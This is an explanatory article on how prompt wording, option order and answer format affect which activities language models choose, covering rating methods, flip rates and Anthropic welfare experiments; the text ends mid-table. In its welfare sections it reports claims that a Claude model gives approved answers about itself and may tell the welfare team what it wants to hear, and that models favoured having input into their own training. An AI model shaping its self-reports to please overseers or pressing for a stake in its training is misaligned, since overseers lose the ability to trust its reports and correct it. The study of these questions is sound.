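# How wording, option order and answer format change the activities language models choose

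## What does it mean to say that a language model prefers an activity?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text piece by piece. Companies train the models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT further, so that they answer questions and carry out tasks. When researchers offer such a model a choice of tasks, or let it do as it likes, it chooses some activities far more often than others. A regular tendency of this kind is an activity preference. The term describes only behaviour, whether or not the model has feelings. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) define preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks", and take no position on whether the 20 models they tested have experiences.

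The difficult word in that definition is "stable". A model that chooses a poem over a spreadsheet every time it gets one exact prompt has a tendency. But if swapping the two options or replacing "prefer" with "enjoy" reverses the choice, the tendency depends on that prompt as well as the model, and calling it the model's preference would be too strong. How much such changes affect the choice is an empirical question, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026.

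### Two ways of asking

An open invitation lets the model do what it likes and lists no options. Wang and colleagues used two. In one, they told the model to write about anything it wanted, in any format and style. In the other, they told it that it had some free time and gave it a computer terminal, web access and a way to signal that it was done. A person or a second model then has to read and classify the free-form answers. Wang and colleagues had one model label the essays and another label the terminal sessions, so what counts as a "contemplative" essay depends partly on the labeller.

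In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options. Wang and colleagues gave the model pairs of everyday questions and had it name the one it would prefer to answer, A or B, on the first line and then answer it. The responses are easy to score because the first line holds a letter. But the researcher chooses the options, so a model can't show a liking for astronomy if no option mentions it, and a model with no preference between the two questions still has to give a letter.

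Even forced-choice prompts differ in small ways. For pairs of occupational tasks, the same researchers told the model that they would assign it one of the two and first wanted to know which it preferred. The model was informing someone else's decision, whereas in the everyday-question version it makes the decision itself. This difference may not matter, but the only way to find out is to try both versions. It therefore helps to use the term "instrument" for one complete way of eliciting a preference, consisting of the prompt format, the answer format and the scoring.

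### The Claude Opus 4 experiment

The first prominent forced-choice test of activities appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer ran before release. This one was Anthropic's first to assess a model's possible welfare, and the forced-choice test, run only on Claude Opus 4, was part of that assessment.

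Anthropic built a synthetic set of tasks that varied in difficulty (easy, medium or hard), expected impact on the world (positive, neutral or negative), topic and type, such as recalling facts or writing something creative. It added "free choice" tasks, such as "Do anything you like", and "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing" or "Discontinue this interaction". Anthropic showed Claude two tasks at a time, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and computed a rating for every task over 75 rounds of comparison. It set zero at the average rating of the opt-out tasks, so the model would, on the whole, rather do a task rated above zero than opt out.

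The strongest result was for harmful tasks, 87.2% of which fell below the opt-out baseline, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. The lowest-rated tasks included engineering a lethal virus and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants, while the highest-rated included a time traveller's monologue, a whimsical deep-sea creature and a guide to building a cheap water filter. Claude favoured free-choice tasks over prescriptive ones and weakly preferred easier tasks. It showed no consistent preference among topics or task types.

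Some of these findings are better supported than others. Chance or an unlucky choice of wording is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 87.2 against 7.9, and the gap fits Anthropic's training of the model to be harmless as well as helpful. A trained refusal still counts as a preference if preference is defined purely by behaviour. The free-choice result has at least two possible explanations. The model may value autonomy, as Anthropic suggested, or it may have chosen "Respond however you wish" because that is about the easiest instruction to follow, and it leaned towards easy tasks in general. Anthropic's overview of its welfare findings lists creative and philosophical interactions among the things Claude preferred, although the forced-choice task experiment found no topic preference. The overview draws on several kinds of test, including unstructured conversations between two copies of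 the model, which turned to philosophy almost every time.

Anthropic did not report how many tasks it used in the experiment, how it ordered the two options, or whether it repeated the comparisons with a different instruction. These omissions are minor in what it called a pilot investigation, but they leave the weaker findings unchecked.

### From choices to ratings

A heap of pairwise choices is hard to read, so researchers compress it into one number per task. Anthropic used the Elo method, which comes from chess. If task A has rating a and task B has rating b, the expected chance that the model picks A is

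P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

Take a task rated 200 points above its rival. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5; ten to that power is about 0.316; and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The model should choose the higher-rated task about 76% of the time. After each comparison both ratings move:

new a = a + K × (result − P),

where the result is 1 if the model chose A and 0 if it did not, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, the favourite in this example gains about 8 points when the model picks it and loses about 24 when the model passes it over. The rival moves by the same amount in the other direction. Upsets carry more information, so they shift the ratings more.

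Updating one comparison at a time has a drawback, which *GenAI Arena* (2024) points out for ratings of image and video generators: the same set of results, fed in a different order, yields different final ratings. Averaging over many reshufflings is one remedy, and *Elo Uncovered* (2023) compares ratings from a single order with averages over 100 reorderings of the same 1,000 results. The more usual remedy is to fit all the choices at once with the Bradley–Terry model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Each task i gets a positive weight w, and

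P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

A computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The two methods use the same curve to convert scores into probabilities. An activity with 3.16 times the weight of its rival has a 3.16/4.16 chance of being chosen, which is 76% again, and multiplying the natural logarithm of a weight by 400/ln 10 (about 174) converts it to the Elo scale. Wang and colleagues scored their experiments this way, with an added term for the model's tendency to favour the first or second position.

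Only differences between ratings are meaningful, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes of the Elo scale. Adding 500 points to every task's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. A set of ratings can therefore show that a model prefers poems to spreadsheets, but not that it would choose either if it could decline both. The opt-out tasks provide the missing zero point, but its position depends on how they are worded. A model trained to be helpful may avoid "Do nothing" for reasons that have little to do with the other task, in which case nearly every harmless task will rate above zero. "Discontinue this interaction" sounds final, and a model might choose a gentler exit more often, which would put more tasks below zero.

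### Flip rates and rank correlations

The flip rate is one of the two main measures researchers use to compare a model's answers across wordings. It is the share of repeated askings, with wording and order varied, in which the model departs from its own majority answer. If a model picks the poem over the other activity in 17 of 20 askings, its flip rate on that pair is 15%.

Studies also use this name for other counts. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), which studies multiple-choice tests, counts a question as flipped if the chosen option changes anywhere in a full rotation of the options. Others compare one original with one reworded version and count the disagreements. These methods can give very different rates. Suppose a model picks the same task from a pair with a probability of 80%, whatever the wording. It departs from its majority answer in 20% of askings, and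 two of its answers disagree 32% of the time. If any change within ten askings counts as a flip, about 89% of such pairs flip.

Rank correlation compares whole orderings. One ranks the tasks by rating under each of two wordings and computes Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders −1, unrelated ones about 0. With five tasks, swapping the top two leaves ρ at 0.9, while exchanging the first and the last drags it down to −0.6. Wang and colleagues used the measure to compare models with one another. The median correlation between two models was 0.79 for ten categories of everyday questions and 0.53 for nine sectors of occupational work.

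A high rank correlation can hide an important change. If a new wording makes opting out more attractive but keeps the other tasks in the same order, the correlation among those tasks is 1, even though a smaller share of them is now above the opt-out baseline.

### Sampling noise comes first

At each step, a language model computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely pieces are drawn. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so someone who tries each wording only once can't tell an effect of wording from this sampling noise.

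The 80% model shows how large the illusion can be. Two identical askings disagree if the first answer is the favourite and the second is not, or the reverse: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A researcher who put each question once in the original wording and once in a paraphrase, and found that 32% of the answers had changed, would have measured only the randomness of the sampling. Task ratings carry the same warning. If the Elo formula also describes what happens when one repeats a single pair, the lead of one task over another fixes how often two identical askings will disagree:

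| Elo lead | Chance of being chosen | Identical askings that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 64% | 46% |
| 200 | 76% | 37% |
| 400 | 91% | 17% |
| 600 | 97% | 6% |

A category of tasks can have a 76% chance of being chosen because the model's choice on every pair varies from one trial to the next, or because the model almost always makes the same choice on a given pair and favours that category in about three quarters of the pairs. A design that shows each pair only once cannot distinguish these two cases.

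The limited evidence suggests that models' inconsistent answers are concentrated in a minority of questions. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each at temperature 1.0. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of question-model pairs produced the same answer in all 33 draws, although 12 of those draws reversed the order of the options. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changes the answer mostly on questions where the model's two leading options have nearly equal probability. None of these studies concerns pastimes, and a choice between two harmless writing tasks, where neither answer is better, could well produce more near-ties than a medical dilemma does.

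Asking the identical question many times shows how often a model's answers change by chance. Subtracting that rate from the changes seen after rewording can hide a real effect, so it is safer to repeat each wording and compare how often the model chooses each activity. If a model chooses one activity 80% of the time and a paraphrase raises that to 90%, answers to the two wordings differ 26% of the time, which is less than the 32% for two answers to the original wording. With models whose internals are open, one can also avoid the randomness by reading off the option to which the model gives the highest probability, as Ok and colleagues did.

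### Paraphrase and framing

A paraphrase is meant to keep the question's meaning, as when "Which task would you rather do?" replaces "Which task do you prefer?" A change of framing also alters what is being asked, or who is asking, as when "most enjoyable" replaces "prefer". If a model's choice changes under a paraphrase by more than random variation would explain, that is evidence against a stable preference. If the choice changes under a new framing, though, the model may have given a sensible answer to a different question. For example, someone can prefer to spend Saturday repairing the roof without finding it the most enjoyable option.

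Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Framing Matters* why the effect of a rewording should be compared with that of a plain paraphrase. They gave three small open models decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They took the majority of several samples as the model's answer, which removes some of the noise. Rewordings that kept the facts but emphasized a particular value flipped 36.3% to 47.2% of the decisions, depending on the model, while plain paraphrases flipped 18.0% to 21.5%. Rewordings that made one option more vivid flipped 8.6% to 17.4%, but the matching paraphrases flipped 11.3% to 18.5%, so those flips don't show an effect of vividness.

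The value-laden versions were written to pull the model away from its original choice, so their figure measures the effect of a deliberate push in one direction, not of ordinary rewording. Their framing is also a milder change than switching from "prefer" to "most enjoyable", because the decision itself stays the same. The figures come from decisions with something at stake, not from choices about how to spend free time. The figure for paraphrases, about one decision in five, is perhaps more troubling.

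### What developers do with the results

Preference measurements are now used outside research. Anthropic inferred that most of Claude's ordinary work matches the model's preferences, because 90% of positive and neutral-impact tasks were above its baseline and harmful requests are rare in real use. In a related test, it let Claude end conversations with 850 simulated users, partly to see whether that ability would be good for the model and partly to characterise its values. In August 2025, the company let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive chats in its consumer products, and its announcement cited the aversion to harm found in its preference tests. Anthropic again included a welfare report in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and Wang and colleagues list the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos among those that report preferences revealed by choices.

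Researchers use similar methods to describe a model's character. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had models choose between pairs of attributes they might have, ranked the attributes by how often the models chose them, and varied the framing to see whether the ranking stayed consistent. Wang and colleagues point out that preferences could also have practical effects, since a model might steer conversations towards the tasks it favours or put less work into others.

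Anthropic wrote that it was not confident that such analyses give meaningful insight into Claude's welfare, and that many of the behaviours are sensitive to training and to the setting in which the model runs. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a later Claude model appears to have learned to give approved answers when asked about itself. This criticism applies more directly to what a model reports about itself than to which of two tasks it does. According to the 2025 card, Eleos AI Research, an outside group that interviewed Claude Opus 4 for the assessment, also found that simple differences in prompting could lead the model either to declare itself a person or to dismiss the idea that it had any welfare to consider. To test whether choices between tasks shift as easily, one can change the question and keep the tasks the same.

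## Does rewording the question change which listed task a model picks?

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered the model the same tasks under six versions of the question and compared the ratings. In a second experiment, on hypothetical choices about the model's own circumstances, adding one sentence changed the answers far more than ordinary rewording did.

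### Six versions of one question

A language model wrote the 3,600 tasks, and Anthropic filtered them for realism. Of these, 3,170 are based on real user requests about coding, writing, analysis and everyday questions. The other 430 include harmful requests (about hacking, privacy or dangerous substances) and open-ended tasks that let the model being tested choose the subject. As in the Claude Opus 4 experiment a year earlier, the model being tested saw two tasks at a time and completed the one it preferred.

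The comparisons ran for 50 rounds under the Swiss system, which is used in chess tournaments. Each round pairs tasks with similar results so far. If every task appears once per round, 50 rounds make 90,000 comparisons, about 1.4% of the nearly 6.5 million possible pairs. Pairing this way saves effort because a lopsided comparison, such as a poem against a plan to wreck someone's car, adds little information. After a few rounds, the harmful tasks are mostly paired with one another.

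| Version | What the prompt contains | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "It is entirely up to you which of them you would like to complete" | (baseline) |
| Casual | Informal wording; the model need not do the task it picks | Wording, and whether any work follows |
| Shared queue | Other agents will complete the leftover tasks | What happens to the rejected task |
| Most enjoyable | Complete the task that seems most enjoyable | The question itself |
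| Most engaging | Complete the task that seems most engaging | The question itself |
| Most helpful | Complete the task that seems most helpful | The question itself |

Most of these versions change the framing of the question. The casual version is the closest to a paraphrase, but it also lets a model pick a gruelling task without having to do it. The shared queue matters for urgent requests because other agents will take whatever tasks are left. One of Mythos Preview's highest-rated tasks was to help a worried owner understand a dog's blood tests before a call to the vet. Under the standard prompt, the owner gets no help if the model chooses something else. With a shared queue, another agent will help the owner, so the model no longer has that reason to choose the task.

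Ratings from different versions of the question correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, except that the "most helpful" version correlated at 0.48 with the ranking of what the model most preferred. Anthropic concluded that the model's preferences are "relatively robust to rewording". It reported the comparison for Mythos Preview only, and gave a range instead of a figure for each version, so the correlation for the casual paraphrase could be anywhere in that range. It also did not say which correlation coefficient it used, although the choice matters.

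### How much can change at a correlation of 0.73?

Many individual choices can reverse while the overall correlation stays high. If the two sets of ratings together follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the chance that two randomly drawn tasks swap places is

arccos(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For unrelated ratings this gives 50%, as it should. At 0.89 it gives 15%, at 0.73 it gives 24%, and at 0.48 it gives 34%. So even without the "helpful" version, the least similar pair of wordings would disagree about the order of roughly one pair of tasks in four. Most of the swaps would be between tasks with similar ratings, where neither order means very much.

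Some of this reshuffling would happen with no rewording at all. A task that meets 50 evenly matched rivals ends up with a rating whose standard error is about

(400/ln 10) × 1/√(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 49 Elo points.

Whether that is a lot depends on how widely the tasks' underlying ratings vary. If their standard deviation is 100 points, two runs of the identical prompt would correlate at only about 0.81, so a large part of the reported range could be sampling noise. If it is 200 points, they would correlate at about 0.94, and 0.73 would be a real effect of wording. Anthropic reported no repeat run of the standard prompt, which would have been the obvious baseline for comparison.

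### "Most helpful" is a different question

Unlike "Which would you like to complete?", the "most helpful" wording requires the model to judge other people's needs, so the 0.48 should not count as a failure of stability.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview picked an immersive artwork about the sensory world of an animal over a low-cost water filter, even though it described the filter as "more useful". It described the artwork as "genuinely captivating". (A guide to building a cheap water filter had been among Claude Opus 4's favourites.) The lower correlation for the "helpful" version is some evidence that the model doesn't apply a single trained rule whatever the question. The correlation isn't zero, though, and tasks that a second model judged helpful tended to rate higher under the standard prompt.

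The same reasoning makes the results for "enjoyable" and "engaging" harder to interpret. The model ranked the tasks similarly even though these are also different questions. Its tendency may be broad enough to cover all three words, or it may treat them as synonyms when the only decision is which task to do next. The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

### Harmful tasks can raise the correlation

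Mythos Preview's lowest-rated tasks all involve doing harm, such as covertly sabotaging a colleague or knocking a company's customer portal offline. The bottom of the ranking hardly varies even between models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that at least 80% of that later model's fifty most avoided tasks fall in the bottom tenth for any other model in the comparison. If different models rank the same tasks at the bottom, a single model probably keeps them there when "like" becomes "enjoy". Those tasks then raise the correlation between the two wordings over the whole set, even if the ordinary tasks change order.

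Spearman's formula makes the size of the effect easy to work out. A task that keeps its rank adds nothing to the sum of squared differences, but it still counts towards n. If a share h of the list stays in the same order at the bottom, then in a long list

ρ(all) ≈ 1 − (1 − h)³ × (1 − ρ(ordinary)).

If 10% of the tasks are harmful and a model ranks them last under both wordings, the correlation between the two full rankings would be 0.27 even if rewording shuffled all the ordinary tasks at random.

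The effect is larger if one correlates the ratings themselves, because the harmful tasks may lie far below everything else. Suppose that their average is D standard deviations below the ordinary average, and that both groups have the same spread and the same correlation r within them. The correlation over the whole set is then

(r + B)/(1 + B), with B = h(1 − h)D².

With h at 10% and D at 3, B is 0.81. Working backwards from the reported figures gives these values for the ordinary tasks:

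| Correlation over all tasks | Ordinary tasks only, if computed on ranks | Ordinary tasks only, if computed on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

These figures are illustrations, since the card doesn't give the number of harmful tasks or the correlation without them. Ten per cent may be a little high, because the 430 unusual tasks make up 12% of the set and some of them are harmless, although a few of the requests modelled on real use may be harmful too. The last row also assumes that harmful tasks rank lowest for helpfulness, which is likely but unconfirmed.

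The correction hardly matters at the top of the range, but at the bottom it makes "relatively robust" a generous description of the ordinary tasks, because a correlation of 0.51 to 0.63 means that between 28% and 33% of pairs of tasks change order. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, since it lowers every observed correlation. The two distortions could roughly cancel, or one could be much larger than the other. Anthropic could check this with its existing data by recomputing the correlations for the 3,170 tasks modelled on ordinary use.

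The same problem appears in published data on a different kind of choice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a dollar to nuclear war. They set each choice inside a writing job (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script) or gave no job at all. The rankings from any two settings correlated at 0.96 on average, but on average about 61% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two settings. Correlations within a single category were sometimes much lower. For the model Qwen, the ranking of lives saved in different parts of the world correlated at only 0.42 between the two least similar settings. Extreme outcomes such as nuclear war raise the overall correlation because their ranks stay the same across settings,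 and harmful requests may have the same effect in a list of tasks.

### Welfare measures against helpfulness

The second experiment in the Mythos Preview card tested trade-offs. In interviews, the model had suggested changes to its situation, such as being able to end conversations or having a say in its training. Anthropic turned each suggestion into a scenario and asked the model whether it would prefer that scenario or one in which Claude helps someone or avoids a harm. At the lowest level, helping meant saving a user several hours, and avoiding harm meant refusing a request such as writing an insulting message. Although these options are not activities and the choices were hypothetical, the experiment is informative here because it varied the wording in two ways and reported both.

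To test small variations, the researchers asked each question 30 times with different wordings and both orders of the options. They had written six phrasings of each welfare scenario and five of each alternative, which presumably explains the 30. Every model departed from its own majority answer less than 24% of the time, and newer models were the most consistent. Mythos Preview's rate was only 8%. That 8% includes sampling noise and any effect of option order, so the effect of rewording alone was probably smaller.

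The larger variations changed who was asking and why. A neutral version simply asked which situation the model would prefer. Another opened with "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team", a third asked about preferences for future Claude models, and a fourth added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card's text has rates for three of these versions, here with minor helpfulness as the alternative:

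| Share of choices for the welfare measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 40% | 47% | 59% |
| Welfare team named | 45% | 80% | 83% or 91% |
| Note about training added | 57% | 90% | 91% or 83% |

The double entries reflect an inconsistency in the card. One paragraph gives Mythos Preview's rate as 83% when the prompt names the welfare team. A later paragraph gives 91% for that version and 83% for the one with the note about training. The later figures are probably swapped, because both other models chose the welfare measure more often with the note, and Anthropic wrote that the models ranked in the same order in every version. If Mythos Preview's rate were 83% with the note, Opus 4.6 would overtake it at 90%. Whichever figure is right, naming the team raised Mythos Preview's rate by at least 24 percentage points.

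A model with a flip rate of 8% can change its answers by that much because the flip rate can stay low even when its usual answer to some pairs of scenarios changes. In a simple case, the model gives its usual answer to each pair 92% of the time. To choose welfare measures 59% of the time overall, it must favour them in about 61% of the pairs, and to choose them 83% of the time, it must favour them in about 89%. Naming the team would then have reversed the usual answer in more than a quarter of the pairs, while the flip rate stayed at 8%.

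Some choices varied much less between models. When the welfare team was named and the alternative was a minor harm, Mythos Preview chose the welfare measure 12% of the time, and the other models chose it 8% to 20% of the time. This resembles the low ranking of harmful tasks in the tournament, and probably has the same cause, since Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm.

Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, with a wider range of alternatives. Again, naming the welfare team made the model choose welfare measures more often, and mentioning the effects of training raised the rate further. Anthropic reasonably concluded that comparisons between models and between measures are more informative than the absolute rates.

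Its own results weaken the second half of that conclusion. When the prompt did not mention Anthropic, input into training fell from first to ninth place among the welfare measures, and input into the deployment of successor models fell from second to twelfth. Consultation about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) rose nine places, and concern about abusive users rose five. Ending conversations, continued deployment and better memory ranked low whether or not the prompt mentioned Anthropic.

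Opus 4.8's reasoning treated having a say in training as speculative when it had no sign that anyone with influence was asking. That is sensible, just as an employee might ask the head of the company for things she wouldn't mention to a stranger. *Opus 4.8 Part 2* offers the less comfortable explanation that Claude tells the welfare team what it wants to hear. The percentages don't show which explanation is right. A useful test would be to say the question came from someone else at Anthropic who has the power to make the changes but no stated interest in model welfare. If the rates stayed high, the asker's power would be the likelier cause.

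### Paraphrase against context

These experiments suggest that light rewording matters less than changing the situation the prompt describes. Trhlik and colleagues tested this contrast directly in another part of their study by asking the five models to choose between pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. The writing jobs were the same as before, and each model answered every pair 20 times in each order and setting. For each question, they tested whether results differed significantly between two settings.

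For Llama-3.3-70B, which was also tested with paraphrases, the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the sampling temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons where there is no real difference, so the temperature result is about what chance alone would produce. The paraphrase result is also weak evidence of an effect, because 30 independent comparisons with no real differences would produce three or more false alarms nearly one time in five.

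This result looks far more reassuring than the paraphrase result from Hwang and colleagues, whose small open models reversed about one decision in five, but the two studies measured different things. Hwang and colleagues counted individual decisions that flipped, while Trhlik and colleagues looked for a systematic change across 105 pairs of countries. A paraphrase could reverse many close decisions in no consistent direction and barely affect the second measure. Trhlik and colleagues also excluded the roughly 20% of answers that changed when the two countries swapped places, which are likely to include many of the close decisions that a paraphrase could reverse.

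The gap between 37% and 10% is still too wide to dismiss, and Llama was not the only model affected by the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons. The setting changed answers even to factual questions, such as which country has the higher life expectancy. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when they had no writing job. A prompt without context is therefore one setting among several, and its answers may not be close to the average across settings. This has not been tested for activity preferences, but a model given a bare choice between two tasks might choose differently if the same pair came up in the middle of a long working session.

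### Rewording the tasks instead of the question

In June 2026, Anthropic reran the 3,600-task tournament for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but reported no comparison between versions of the question. It added an experiment that kept the question the same and rewrote the tasks. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic produced versions of 50 tasks that differed in one property, such as harm or difficulty, and were otherwise as similar as possible. It then measured how often each version won against a fixed set of reference tasks.

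In the Mythos Preview tournament, harder tasks tended to get higher ratings, most strongly from Mythos Preview itself. But hard tasks in that set were usually also novel and complex, so the correlation could not isolate difficulty. When Anthropic later varied difficulty within a task, every model's liking for the task rose with difficulty up to a middle level and then fell, and Opus 4.8's began to fall earliest. So whether a model appears to like hard tasks depends partly on how researchers measure it. Without a second version of the question, it's also unclear how much of the difference from one Claude model to the next would remain if the question were reworded.

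Most models also chose a task less often when its description was either very warm or not warm at all. An insulting tone lowered their preference for the same task too, though Anthropic found no such drop for Sonnet 5. Two descriptions of the same task can therefore get different ratings even when the question is identical.

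## Does rewording an open invitation change what a model does?

When a prompt lists no options, rewording it can change the subject a model picks, or lead the model to write a file instead of reading one or to ask for instructions. The few studies that reworded such prompts suggest that a model usually does the same general kind of activity, but how often it does any particular thing can change a great deal. The best-known results don't compare wordings, and some of what looks like the model's choice may come from the set-up.

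### Claude Opus 4 in conversation with itself

In its welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them invitations such as "You have complete freedom" or "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their existence. They then expressed profuse gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or silence shown as blank space. Anthropic called this late phase the "spiritual bliss" attractor state because conversations kept drifting into it.

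Anthropic used more than one wording but did not report the results for each. The broad category "consciousness or its own existence" could have shown little difference between wordings, because the figures were so close to 100%.

Letting the models end the conversation at any time did make a difference. They stopped after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual phase began, though they still discussed consciousness and thanked each other. Someone who had seen only these short conversations would have no reason to list meditative silence among the model's favourite activities, as a reader of the 30-turn conversations might.

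The option to leave may have ended the conversations before the spiritual phase had time to develop. The early turns followed the same pattern in both set-ups, which fits that explanation. Knowing it could leave may also have changed how the model talked. Either way, a model that has to keep replying after it has run out of things to say is not showing what it would do with free time. The open invitation can't be the whole cause of the spiritual phase, because the model also reached it within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions in automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role.

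### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave single models more free time. His software ran each model in a loop. In every cycle, the model could reason, save or read notes in a permanent memory, and message a human operator. The software started the next cycle with the full history and the model's closing message, which served as a private note to itself. The central instruction was "You have no external task and can do what you want."

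Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 invented a variant of an ant-inspired search algorithm, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by stepping through the code in its reasoning. Gemini tested its self-knowledge by predicting its own first action in the next cycle, but its prediction was wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 began one run by applying to itself the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced.

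If the 18 labels were assigned to the models at random, three or more models would get the same label in all their runs only about 1% of the time, so the models probably do differ. The table is much weaker evidence about any single model, because a model that chose projects only 40% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about 6% of the time. Szeider also set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which reduces the variation between runs, although Grok 4, at a temperature of 0, fell into a different group each time. He did not report how runs were assigned to patterns, or whether the person assigning them knew which model had produced each run.

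He never varied the wording of the instruction, and the rest of the prompt was far from neutral. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration", told it that it existed in cycles, and ended with "Enjoy!" Reading about its own cycles and memory gives a model an obvious subject to philosophize about. The operator's replies also differed between runs. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, and Gemini then chose "emergence" as its first topic.

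Claude Opus 4.1 turned to its own nature under Szeider's prompt, much as its predecessor had under Anthropic's, which is some evidence that the tendency doesn't depend on one wording. But both set-ups drew attention to the model's unusual situation, and neither study shows what Claude would do if the invitation came with ordinary work, such as unfinished spreadsheets.

### Prompts with almost no content

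*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) goes much further in removing instructions. The researchers gave 16 open models 36 short fragments to continue and collected 256,000 samples. There were six fragments in each of six styles: conversational softeners, openings for step-by-step reasoning, declarative statements, rhetorical questions, openings for informative prose, and bare punctuation. Together AI's summary of the work, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), gives "Actually," and a single full stop as examples.

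Each model family had a characteristic subject. GPT-OSS produced programming in 27.1% of its samples and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion more than the others did (4.6%, against less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

To see whether these profiles depended on the prompts, the researchers split the 36 fragments at random into two halves and compared the subjects each half produced. They repeated this ten times, and the two halves always gave very similar results. But each half contained three fragments from every style, so this comparison couldn't detect an effect of style. When the researchers compared the styles with each other, the subjects did differ. Mathematics and programming ranked at or near the top after softeners, step-by-step openings and punctuation, while openings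 for informative prose produced more medicine and biology. The paper shows the distribution of subjects for each style but doesn't give a single number for the size of the difference, although it does for the random halves.

The claim in Together AI's summary that the same patterns kept reappearing however the prompts varied is too strong. It holds for fragments of one style, which are the closest thing in the study to paraphrases. But the styles were not really neutral. For example, step-by-step reasoning is common in mathematics problems, so a fragment in that style naturally leads to mathematics.

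These outputs also differ from activity preferences because the researchers left out the chat template, the hidden markers that show where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without them, a model receives no invitation and just continues a text, so the results reflect which texts its training made likely more than what it does when offered free time. The template also has a large effect on answers to identically worded requests. When the researchers asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers with the template mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

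### Studies that reworded the invitation

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave Anthropic models three invitations, 100 times each. One told the model to talk about anything it wanted. The other two asked what it would "most like to talk about or work on", either "if you could select anything" or "if given complete freedom". A second model extracted five keywords from every reply, and the researchers took the top two themes for each wording.

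When Tagliabue and Dung compared the top two themes from each of three wordings, they found four different themes for each model. Perfect agreement would have left two and no agreement would have left six, so the leading themes overlapped only in part. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. If every reply counted for one theme, and two themes had true shares of 30% and 25%, a batch of 100 replies would put them in the wrong order about one time in four. The first invitation also asks the model to start talking, whereas the other two ask it to name a favourite, so the invitations differ in framing as well as wording.

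Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) come closer to a proper test of paraphrase in *Read and Ignore*. They placed models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, where an agent could list, read and write files, run code or stop. Each run lasted up to 50 turns. Across ten models and three open prompts, including "Do what you want.", agents read the workplace records in 97% of runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 19%.

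For two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tried four rewordings in each of the four workplaces, ten times per combination. Adding up the four workplaces gives these totals:

| Invitation | Llama: runs that produced something | Qwen: runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
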